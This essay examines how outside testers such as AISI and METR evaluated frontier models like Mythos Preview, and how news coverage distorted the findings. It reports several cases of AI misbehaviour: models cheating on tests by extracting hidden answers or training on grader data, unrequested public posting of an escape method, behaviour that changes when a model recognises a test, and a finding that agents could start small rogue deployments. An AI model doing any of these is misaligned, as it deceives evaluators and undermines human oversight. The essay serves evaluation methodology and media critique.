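The proposal goes further than a draft bill that Anthropic had privately shared with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators under the draft would register with the Commerce Department, review each developer regularly and report any imminent severe risk within 72 hours. But the government could stop a model only by going to a federal judge, and only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more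 than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The draft would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, whereas in the November essay Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. If Congress adopted the draft's approach instead of the essay's, Illinois's audit requirement might not survive.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, has long accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or getting rules that serve a company at the public's expense. In October 2025, he described the company's strategy as "based on fear-mongering". In August 2026, he compared plans for an industry testing body to the DMV, the American driving licence offices known for long queues. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes Sacks as predicting that models would have to wait in line for tests, that China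 would win as a result, and that the system would become "pure regulatory capture". He made the same charge against the November plan, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

Anthropic would probably gain something from such a law. It already employs large safety teams and has evaluators on site, so complying would cost its rivals more. The claim that the rules would crush start-ups is weaker. The framework behind the draft bill exempts smaller companies, covering a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. At $500 million in revenue, even a $1 million audit would cost only 0.2% of that revenue. Delay could cost far more, so Sacks's worry about queues is more serious than the worry about fees. Addressing it would require enough trained evaluators and a deadline for their work, but not a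 deadline that automatically clears an untested model when it passes.

Others object that Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, and that some safety experts think the plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

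Even if Sacks is right about Anthropic's motives, mandatory testing could be worthwhile. Capture is most likely if Anthropic helps to write the tests, picks its own evaluator from the licensed firms and pays that evaluator directly. A law could assign evaluators to developers, pay the evaluators from a common fund and let them publish conclusions without a developer's approval. Anthropic would then face the same risk of an unwelcome result as its rivals.

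## Running the test and stating what it shows

Once an evaluator has access, the value of the test depends on the tasks, comparisons, budget and scoring they choose. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made these choices twice when testing Mythos Preview. It published results for an early checkpoint in April 2026 and for a stronger one that Anthropic supplied later.

### The claim and the tasks

An evaluator should write down the claim, and the result that would count against it, before running the test. AISI tested whether Mythos Preview could carry out attacks by itself once a person had told it to and given it network access. That ability is only part of what Anthropic announced. AISI's targets were practice systems, so the results are weak evidence of how well the model finds unknown flaws in Firefox or Linux.

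One of the two kinds of task AISI used was capture-the-flag, in which the tester hides a short piece of text (the flag) in a vulnerable system and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Scoring is easy because the model either retrieves the flag or doesn't. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, the hardest of four levels. Before April 2025, no model could complete any task at that level.

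Each capture-the-flag task tests a few skills in isolation, whereas a real attack may need dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also used cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. The early checkpoint finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. The second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system, and the early checkpoint could not finish it.

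Some tasks have to be hard enough for the best model to fail. AISI has six shorter tasks that it estimates would take an expert eight to 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. So the model can do 12-hour tasks of this kind, but these results don't show where it would start to fail.

METR ran into the same problem. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer.

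### Baseline models and checkpoints

A tester needs baseline models to find out how much danger a new model adds. AISI ran older models from Anthropic and OpenAI on The Last Ones with the same token limit, though some got only five attempts at the largest budget. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

A tester should ideally report how models compare both at equal tokens and at equal cost, because tokens from different models have different prices. The security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. But Anthropic had said that Mythos might cost five times as much as an Opus model, and XBOW found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often worked as well or better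 for less money. Comparing models at equal tokens helps to show which is more capable, while comparing them at equal cost shows what an attacker could get for a given sum.

The tester also has to record which checkpoint they used. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Anthropic's partners had this version, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, the same as the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview.

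A model's safeguards can also change between the test and the release. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, but AISI could not verify that the final configuration worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

### Getting the model's best performance

Testers should adjust their prompts and scaffold on tasks that are not in the scored test, and finish before that test begins. Otherwise they may tune the set-up until it suits the test. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes choosing a scaffold and fixing spurious failures on a small development set, then making six independent attempts at each task in a larger test set. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but the process usually takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment breaks, tasks need repairs and people have to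 review suspicious runs.

The token budget can matter a great deal. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its harder capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million on its ranges. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined whether such budgets are large enough. Most of them work at AISI, and they used its results for the newer Mythos checkpoint. They compared each model's score at the full budget with its score at half the budget and converted the difference into a rate:

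gain per tenfold increase in tokens = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

A model that scores 60%, for example, with 25 million tokens and 63% with 50 million is gaining about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues treated a model as having levelled off if it was gaining less than one point at that same tenfold rate. On AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, none of the ten models they examined had levelled off at 50 million tokens.

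Extra tokens help much less in some subjects than in others. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, six models gained about 12 points on average when their token budget rose from one million to ten million. On HealthBench, a medical test, they gained only 0.3 points from a far larger proportional increase. A tester therefore can't assume that a budget is large enough for one test just because it was large enough for another.

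Small budgets also tend to hide progress. Newer models usually score higher at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably. Giving Mythos Preview and an older model the same small budget may therefore understate Mythos's lead. AISI accepts this drawback when it tracks progress over time. For that purpose it limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task, because without the limit the latest models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon.

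AISI told each model whether it had completed the task, but gave no hints about partial progress. This seems fair for hacking, since a real attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked. It might be less fair for a task like designing an experiment, where a user would have no right answer to check against.

### What ten attempts can show

The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones twice as often as the early one, but ten attempts are few. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples. If *p* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96, the ends of the interval are:

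(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For three successes in ten, this gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%.

| Model and range | Finished | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Newer Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Newer Mythos Preview, Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
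| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |

The intervals for the two Mythos checkpoints overlap a lot, but overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference. If both checkpoints had a true completion rate of 45%, two sets of ten attempts would differ by at least the observed three successes about 26% of the time by chance. These counts don't establish that the newer checkpoint is better. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, a tester would need about 42 attempts per checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At up to 100 million tokens per attempt, that could take more than four billion tokens per checkpoint.

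Counting steps gives more information about each attempt than recording only success or failure, because it distinguishes a model that reaches step 31 from one that reaches step 2. The early checkpoint averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, three of which reached step 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Even its failed attempts therefore probably got a little further than Opus 4.6, which averaged 16.

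The steps within an attempt depend on each other, so ten attempts at a 32-step task give much less information than 320 separate tests. Three of Mythos's attempts completed all 32 steps and the rest averaged 18, so the standard deviation between attempts must be at least 7 steps. If Opus 4.6 varied as much, the 95% interval for the six-step gap between the models' averages would run from just below zero to more than 12. The gap is better evidence for Mythos than its three full completions against none for Opus 4.6, but it comes from only one network.

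Results on other tasks help more, because they reduce the chance that the gap comes from one model happening to suit one network. The newer checkpoint also did better on Cooling Tower. If the early checkpoint also had ten attempts there, it finished three of 20 across the two ranges, and the newer one finished nine of 20. Two equally good models would show a gap that large less than 10% of the time.

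The capture-the-flag tests add 355 attempts, five at each of 71 tasks. Attempts at the same task tend to turn out alike, so a tester shouldn't treat all 355 as independent results. AISI allows for this when it calculates time horizons. It randomly selects tasks, then randomly selects attempts at each one, recalculates the time horizon, and repeats this 1,000 times. The spread of these estimates shows how much the time horizon depends on which tasks AISI happened to include.

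### Reading the transcripts

A score can be wrong even with thousands of attempts if the model cheated or the test was faulty. The clearest example is METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI at first offered only to a small group of partners. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a version without the usual guardrails and the model's raw reasoning. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

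| How METR counts detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond existing ones, based mainly on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. If METR had not read the transcripts, it might have reported the 270-hour figure as a dramatic jump in ability.

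Mythos Preview cheated as well. In one of Anthropic's own tests, the model had to make a training program faster, and it moved the work into an untimed part of the program. In a forecasting test, it found the data the grader would use and trained on them. Anthropic excluded these runs from its scores.

It can be hard to decide what counts as cheating in a hacking test. A model that attacks the scoring system instead of the target has shown some hacking skill, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test, but it hasn't shown that it could do the task. The tester should set the rule for cheating beforehand, count such runs separately, and publish the results with and without them if the two differ much.

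Transcripts also help to explain failures, because they can show whether a model refused, ran out of tokens or met a broken tool.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, either holding back or taking risks because they think nothing is real. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment, and OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that awareness of being tested limits what the alignment results can show. This is a bigger problem for tests of how a model chooses to behave than for tests of what it can do, since a working exploit demonstrates the capability whatever the model believed. A failure is harder to interpret, because a model that holds back can look like one that can't do the task. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had caught it. If future models misbehaved much less, METR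 would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

### Interpreting successes, failures and rising scores

One genuine success shows that a model can do a task under the conditions of the test, but not that it is reliable or would succeed under harder conditions. On AISI's ranges, the model starts with access to a network that has no active defenders and little security software, and it is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once inside, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

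The early checkpoint's failure at Cooling Tower is weak evidence about attacks on industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office computing that comes before the industrial part. The newer checkpoint got through in three of ten attempts. A failure shows only that this checkpoint did not succeed with this scaffold, budget and number of attempts. The tester can make the result more convincing by adding attempts, improving the elicitation and ruling out refusals, but cannot prove that the model lacks the capability.

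If a model's score is still rising at the largest budget tested, that score is a lower bound on what the model can do. In April, the early checkpoint was still making progress on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more. The average of 22 steps is therefore an estimate of the model's performance at that budget, and is probably lower than what an attacker with more money could achieve with it.

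Even a score that has levelled off needs interpretation. McFadyen and colleagues found that both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer Mythos checkpoint levelled off on The Last Ones before 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability at a low score, while Mythos levelled off when it was completing most of the steps. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold, and they warn that a better one might change either limit.

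### Outside tests of biology and AI research

Hacking is unusually easy to score. With biological weapons, testers can't responsibly let a model or its user carry out the whole task, so they have to judge plans and knowledge instead. Anthropic had more than a dozen outside specialists question an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview, without safeguards, about developing a weapon from the first idea to its use. They rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert).

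The median rating was 2, meaning that the model would save an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. The experts found that the model was very good at summarising research from several fields but poor at telling good ideas from bad ones, and that it tended to propose needlessly complicated methods. Anthropic had said it would take a median of 2 as a meaningful sign that a model could help with known weapons, and the model reached that threshold. The sign for new weapons was a 4 from at least a third of the experts, which the model did not get.

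Ratings like these depend on who gives them, so Anthropic also ran a trial with comparison groups. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 possible errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used Opus 4.6. No one produced a complete procedure, and the Mythos group's average was well above the 1.8 errors that Anthropic would have considered notable.

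The lead over Opus 4.6 may be partly luck. In an earlier trial, people who used the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, though they could spread their work over four days instead of three. Groups of about ten people can easily differ by about one error because of who happens to be in them.

Outsiders played a larger part in another test. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied an unpublished task in which Mythos Preview had to predict how well RNA sequences work and design better ones. Anthropic ran the model eight times and sent the results to Dyno, which graded them by the rules it had used for 57 human participants since 2018. On average, the model beat at least three-quarters of the participants at both prediction and design, but did not beat the best person at either. Since the sequences were unpublished, the model could not have memorised the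 answers. Its limit of one million tokens was far smaller than AISI's, so it might have done better with more. The result is an early sign of useful skill in biology, but the task is very far from a test of making a weapon.

The main outside test of autonomy measured what the model could do alone in AI research. An early snapshot of Mythos was given an unpublished machine-learning problem and rediscovered four of the five key insights. The third-party summary of the system card names METR as the tester, but Anthropic's card does not identify who ran the task. An estimate based on a simpler version of the problem suggests that an experienced research engineer would have needed several days to a week to think of, test and implement what Mythos found.

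Five insights from one problem are too few to calculate a useful success rate. The transcripts are more informative. In them, the problem's designers saw the model test hypotheses, fix its own failures and find details that they considered real insights. They also saw it judge its ideas badly and draw overconfident conclusions. The model had too little time to run many experiments, so the result is a lower bound. But the problem suited an AI unusually well, because it was self-contained and gave quick feedback on each attempt. Much real research has neither feature, so the result could overstate how useful the model would be in a laboratory.

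For both fields, the system card gives only Anthropic's summary of the outside findings, whereas AISI published its own account of its hacking tests.

### Publishing the result with its limits

A published result should include the conditions readers need to interpret it. For AISI's April test, a short statement might read: "An early checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts (95% interval 11% to 60%), while Claude Opus 4.6 finished it in none of ten. Each attempt started inside the network and could use up to 100 million tokens. The model was still making progress at that limit, and nobody was defending the network." The full report should add the scoring rules, the scaffold and a chart of the score at each token budget, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend.

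Evaluators should also disclose who could have changed their report. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR wrote that it had not changed any conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the test as robust formal oversight.

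For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between mid-February and mid-March. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company. The agents did well on long engineering tasks whose results were easy to check, but much worse when they needed stealth or strategic judgement. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

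Sometimes the public gets only the developer's summary of a test. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that METR's tests were consistent with its view that AI progress inside the company was in line with current trends. Readers can learn from this that METR did not contradict Anthropic, but not how hard METR tried or what result would have counted as a contradiction.

The US government's institute, CAISI, has probably tested more withheld models than it has described in public. NIST's May announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reported more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often gave CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none. The announcement contained no scores and did not name the unreleased models. CAISI has published detailed results for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company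 Z.ai. That 21-page report covers the benchmarks, the test set-up and comparisons with earlier American and Chinese models, and separates CAISI's results from those the developer reported. CAISI could publish most of this information for a withheld American model without revealing how to carry out an attack.

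## How news coverage changes the claim

Few people read a 244-page system card. Most rely on a reporter's summary, which an editor then shortens into a headline. The conditions attached to a result are the easiest part to cut, so a claim can change a great deal even if nobody knowingly writes anything false.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In its post of 14 February 2019, OpenAI wrote that it was withholding the trained GPT-2 model because of concerns about malicious uses. It did not call the model "too dangerous". In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged that the model repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. It added that a good sample usually took a few tries and that its staff had picked the published samples by hand.

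The headlines that day were about an AI too dangerous to release. The Next Web traced this partly to an email OpenAI sent to selected journalists, who agreed not to publish before a set time. The email was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing such models in general. OpenAI later explained that it had worried mainly about text generators as a class, and that it didn't know whether GPT-2 was dangerous but could not be sure it was safe. The headlines applied the general worry to GPT-2 itself. The Next Web thought most of the articles were quite deep, but many people see only the headline.

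Reporters also had few independent people to ask, because OpenAI had shown the large model to journalists but, as far as the researcher Matt Gardner knew, not to any researchers. An expert who has not used a model can question the developer's reasoning but can't say whether the published samples are typical.

The Next Web overcorrected by saying that GPT-2 was "clearly" not too dangerous, which no outside test had shown. It also said that OpenAI had trained the model on millions of Reddit posts, but the training data came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

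Bau (2026), in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, recalled that withholding GPT-2 had felt like "theater", because OpenAI had nothing at stake and the model turned out to be fine. Bau found the case for restraint much clearer with Mythos Preview. GPT-2 did later prove fairly harmless, but that is weak evidence about whether OpenAI was sincere in February 2019, before anyone had studied how people might misuse the model.

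### Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic's own claims in April 2026 were much stronger than OpenAI's had been, so reporters had less to add. One newspaper ran Thomas Friedman's New York Times column as *Anthropic's restraint is a terrifying warning sign* (2026), a headline that presents the decision to withhold the model as evidence of the danger. An Australian site ran almost the same text under the headline *Anthropic has released a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview*, and added that it could be catastrophic. The two headlines nearly contradict each other about whether Anthropic released the model.

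Friedman wrote that the announcement was "not a publicity stunt" because technology companies had been discussing the model privately with the Trump administration. His sources were technologists involved in the matter. Their account shows that people took the model seriously, but not that they had tested it.

The column then moved from flaws in software to attacks on the physical world. Anthropic had reported flaws in every major operating system and browser. Friedman pointed out that such software runs power grids and hospitals, and wrote that children could take down the grid by accident. That would require the grid's computers to contain one of the flaws, the children to be able to reach those computers, the exploit to work with the defences on, and control of a computer to be enough to cut the power. Anthropic had not tested any of this on a power grid.

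News coverage reported large totals without saying how many of the findings people had checked. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's latest AI model identifies 'thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities'* placed these flaws in "every major operating system and every major web browser", which a reader could take to mean thousands in each. Anthropic's statement, as Friedman quoted it, said only that the thousands included some in each. Neither version mentioned that people had checked just 198 reports.

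Tom's Hardware put the 198 in the headline of its later, sceptical article, which made new mistakes. It wrote that Mythos could not exploit any of the Linux flaws it found, but Anthropic had said this only about attacks over a network. It also described about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 projects as more than 7,000 pieces of software. This made the ten complete takeovers look like a success in 0.14% of projects instead of about 1%.

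Checking a claim against the wrong document can also mislead. flyingpenguin found the word "thousands" only once in the system card, describing transcripts that Anthropic had reviewed. But Anthropic made its claim about thousands of flaws in its public statement and technical post, so the claim's absence from the system card does not show that the press invented it.

### An instructed escape told as a revolt

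According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* (2026), the early version of Mythos Preview that escaped its test environment had been told to get past the network restrictions and contact a researcher. It also posted its method on public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Powerful AI Model Broke Out Of Its Digital Cage* said that the model "defied" security parameters and then bragged to a researcher by email. It did not mention that the model had been instructed to escape. It did quote Anthropic as saying that the model notified the researcher "as requested", so readers could have noticed that the email was part of the task. The article also said that unreleased models were particularly vulnerable to cyberattacks, but the warnings it cited were about attacks that such models might make more likely.

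Landymore's headline, *Anthropic Warns That "Reckless" Claude Mythos Escaped a Sandbox Environment During Testing*, mentions that this was a test. That is better, but to prevent misunderstanding it would also have to mention that the model was told to escape. Escaping when told to shows hacking skill, while escaping against instructions also shows that the developer can't rely on the model to obey, which calls for different precautions. In this test, only the public posting was evidence that the model might not obey.

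### Officials' reactions as evidence

Bloomberg, reporting on the US Treasury's urgent meeting with bank chiefs, wrote that regulators' caution "echoes Anthropic's own prudence". A reader could easily take this as a second opinion on Anthropic's claim, but The Star's *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite* (2026) reports that the Treasury's technology team was still trying to get access to Mythos about a week after the meeting. Other parts of the government may have known more, since Anthropic had briefed American officials before the announcement.

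A Bloomberg article carried by The Star also reported that the apparent urgency of the meeting had helped to alarm officials and bankers outside the United States. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, then spoke of waking up to find that Anthropic "may have" cracked cyber risk wide open. Bailey and other financial stability experts did not know enough to judge how big an advance Mythos was. Anthropic's warning had led to the meeting, and news of the meeting had caused more alarm, which was then reported as news without any new test of the model.

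In a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, contrasted Mythos with the Strait of Hormuz, whose location and size everyone knows, and called the model an "unknown, unknown".

An official's reaction is informative only if it would have been different had the claim been false. Suppose a reader thinks Anthropic's claim is 50% likely to be true. A meeting costs little, so officials might call one with 90% probability if the claim is true and 80% if Anthropic has exaggerated. After hearing about the meeting, the reader should be only about 53% confident:

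0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

A second meeting called because of the first should move the reader even less.

The BBC report pointed readers to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had published the only independent test of Mythos's hacking skills. But it said the institute had suggested that Mythos was not dramatically better than "Opus 4". AISI had compared Mythos with Opus 4.6 and other models, and only Mythos had completed the simulated attack on a company network. By contrast, The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* included the institute's main caveat, that the simulated networks were small and weakly defended.

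### How sceptics stretched AISLE's experiment

The Decoder's headline went beyond the evidence in a different way, saying that small open models were finding the same bugs. The article cited two studies in support. In one, AISLE had small models examine code that it had already picked out. The other, by Vidoc Security, used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are neither small nor open. The body of the article was more careful, saying that neither study disputed Mythos's overall performance and that most of the small models had also raised false alarms about repaired code.

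Fort had written that AISLE was "not claiming Mythos is not capable", but this and most of the experiment's other limits came at the end of a long post. The less careful summary at the top stated that eight models had detected Mythos's FreeBSD "exploit", when they had detected the flaw.

Marcus kept the most important condition, writing that open models could do a fair amount of what Mythos did "in a simplified preparation". Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, left it out of *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, his reply to Friedman. Newport listed four pieces of outside evidence against the alarm: one about the Firefox test, a post by the head of Hugging Face, Fort's experiment and a remark by Bruce Schneier. Three of the four came from Fort's experiment, since Schneier had relied on it and, as a reader pointed out in the comments, the Hugging Face post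 was only quoting it.

Newport's account of the Hugging Face post also omits a condition of the test. AISLE had written that it took the flaws, "isolated the relevant code" and ran them through small models. Newport described the first and last steps but left out isolating the code, which makes the task much easier.

| Source | Description of AISLE's result |
|---|---|
| Fort's list of limits | The models saw only the relevant function, often with hints, and built no exploits |
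| Fort's summary | Small models "recovered much of the same analysis" from isolated code |
| Marcus | Open models can do a fair amount of what Mythos can, in a simplified set-up |
| Newport | All eight models "discovered the same issue" |
| The Decoder's headline | The myth of Mythos "crumbles" |

In a later comment on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort called the tests of small models "toy experiments" and said that AISLE's discoveries of new flaws were the real evidence that it could match Mythos.

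Newport had better arguments than the AISLE test. He pointed out that AI had found flaws before, as Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with more than 500 zero-days. He also noted that Mythos scored 83.1% on a well-known security benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, and called this solid incremental progress. That fairly describes a gain of 16.5 points, but Mythos also failed about half as often. Newport did not mention the much wider gap between the two models in the Firefox test. The missing defences made that test easier for both models, so they don't explain the gap.

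Newport concluded that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone independent has checked them. This is reasonable advice for deciding what to believe about Mythos, but not for deciding whether to take an easy precaution.

### Was the announcement a publicity stunt?

Tom's Hardware called Mythos a sales pitch, partly because Anthropic wants contracts with large firms and governments. The Stratechery article *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* expressed sympathy for people who accuse the company of scare-mongering, and noted that Anthropic released Fable just two months after withholding Mythos. But Anthropic had said in April that it wanted customers to eventually use models of this class safely, so releasing Fable is consistent with that.

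Anthropic would have gained attention from the announcement whether the danger was real or exaggerated, so the attention can't show which it was. Evidence about motive would have to come from elsewhere, such as internal messages in which staff called the risk small while the company publicly called it large. Tom's Hardware offered no such evidence.

According to The Decoder, sources told the Financial Times that Anthropic was holding Mythos back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. If this is right, the refusal to release the model is weaker evidence of danger than Friedman's headline implied. It would not show that the danger was invented, since a company can be both short of computing capacity and worried about hackers.

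Some people who believed the warning still thought Anthropic had delivered it badly. They argued that the public reasonably expects companies to act for commercial reasons, so Anthropic should have arranged its partnerships quietly and let AISI publish first. The same facts would have met less suspicion from a body with nothing to sell. Anthropic instead announced Project Glasswing with a polished web page that looked like a product launch. If people come to see such warnings as advertising, they may ignore a later one that matters more.

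Supporters of the announcement replied that people with software to protect needed to hear about the danger quickly, without waiting for proof that would satisfy every sceptic. A rumour or leak might have caused as much suspicion and given those people less useful information. Some critics would also have dismissed AISI's results, on the grounds that the institute works closely with the companies.

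The need for speed is a better reason for warning the public than for publishing without AISI's results. Anthropic's partners could have started work without publicity, but banks and volunteer maintainers outside the programme could not prepare for something they had not heard of. AISI's results followed so soon after the announcement that Anthropic and AISI could probably have published on the same day if AISI had received the model a little earlier. Even then, AISI could not have confirmed the claim about thousands of unknown flaws, because it did not test that claim.

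The dispute is also about whether warnings damage trust in AI more generally. In August 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that warnings by AI leaders were the main cause of the public's negative view of AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). He blamed decades-old distrust of companies and governments. He may be right, but he is defending his own conduct, and separating the two causes would require survey evidence.

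### What research on AI news has measured

Older studies found that AI news depended heavily on companies and was mostly favourable to them. Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024) describes a 2018 study of British news, led by J. Scott Brennen, in which nearly 60% of the articles were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry supplied 33% of the distinct sources, almost twice the share from universities. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues later reviewed 30 studies and found that coverage was largely positive and treated AI mainly as an economic subject.

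In *The Many Morals of AI* (October 2026), Piper and Pearman found much more caution in North American news coverage of AI than in coverage from elsewhere. They collected 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 comparison articles from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They asked two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to state each article's lesson, reduce it to two or three keywords and rate the article's tone. People who checked the keywords for 100 of the articles judged 96% of GPT-4o's and 82% of Gemini's to be at least moderately relevant. The two models agreed only moderately about which keywords were most common.

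North American articles about AI were more likely to carry lessons about risk, greed and exploitation, and less likely to carry lessons about progress or cooperation. They were also more negative in tone, but so was North American news on other subjects:

| Region | AI articles with a negative tone | Other articles with a negative tone |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| The other three regions | 12.8% to 14.7% | 14.9% to 24.5% |

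Cautionary lessons were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American AI coverage than in the other regions' coverage. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap fell to 5.0 points. They concluded that much of the caution goes with a general habit of negative reporting rather than a special fear of AI. But a story can be negative because it warns about AI, so adjusting for tone may also remove some of the caution the study set out to measure. Piper and Pearman acknowledge that their method can't establish causation.

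The older findings and the new one are compatible, because an article can rely on a company for its facts and still be alarming. The first reports about Mythos did both. Reporters may be less wary when a company warns about its product than when it boasts about it, even though the evidence comes from the company in both cases.

None of these studies covers Mythos, since the articles Piper and Pearman studied end in September 2024. They also measure what news organisations published rather than what readers believed. No study seems to have measured how coverage changes beliefs about a withheld model. The Next Web was guessing when it wrote in 2019 that the public probably still believed GPT-2 was too dangerous to release.

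Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read a headline about Mythos, the full article or a short summary with the test conditions, and then asking what the model had done and how likely it was to succeed against a well-defended company. If 60% of one group and 50% of another held a particular false belief, they would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would have to ask again some weeks later to see whether the effect lasts.

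### Questions for a reporter or reader

For AI as Normal Technology's *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan read more than 50 articles from five publications and listed ways the articles misled readers. The list mostly concerns exaggerated benefits. For example, a 2019 article about teaching software relied almost entirely on the company's spokespeople. Many of the pitfalls apply equally to exaggerated dangers, including treating a company's staff as neutral, repeating its publicity, and giving performance figures without explaining them.

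Some of Kapoor and Narayanan's warnings about AI coverage need adapting for claims about danger. They warn against describing AI as acting independently of people, but models like Mythos do carry out long tasks without help, so a reporter has to find out what people asked for and what the model did beyond that. They also warn against presenting experts who explain a tool's limits as mere "skeptics". When the claim is about danger, the sceptics may have products to sell too, and their evidence needs the same checks as the developer's.

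- Did the model attack a real system, a practice system or a single piece of software with some defences off?
- What had people told the model to do, and which of its actions went beyond that?
- Does the article give the number of attempts or checked reports behind each total?
- Has each person quoted used the model, seen test results or only heard about it from the developer?
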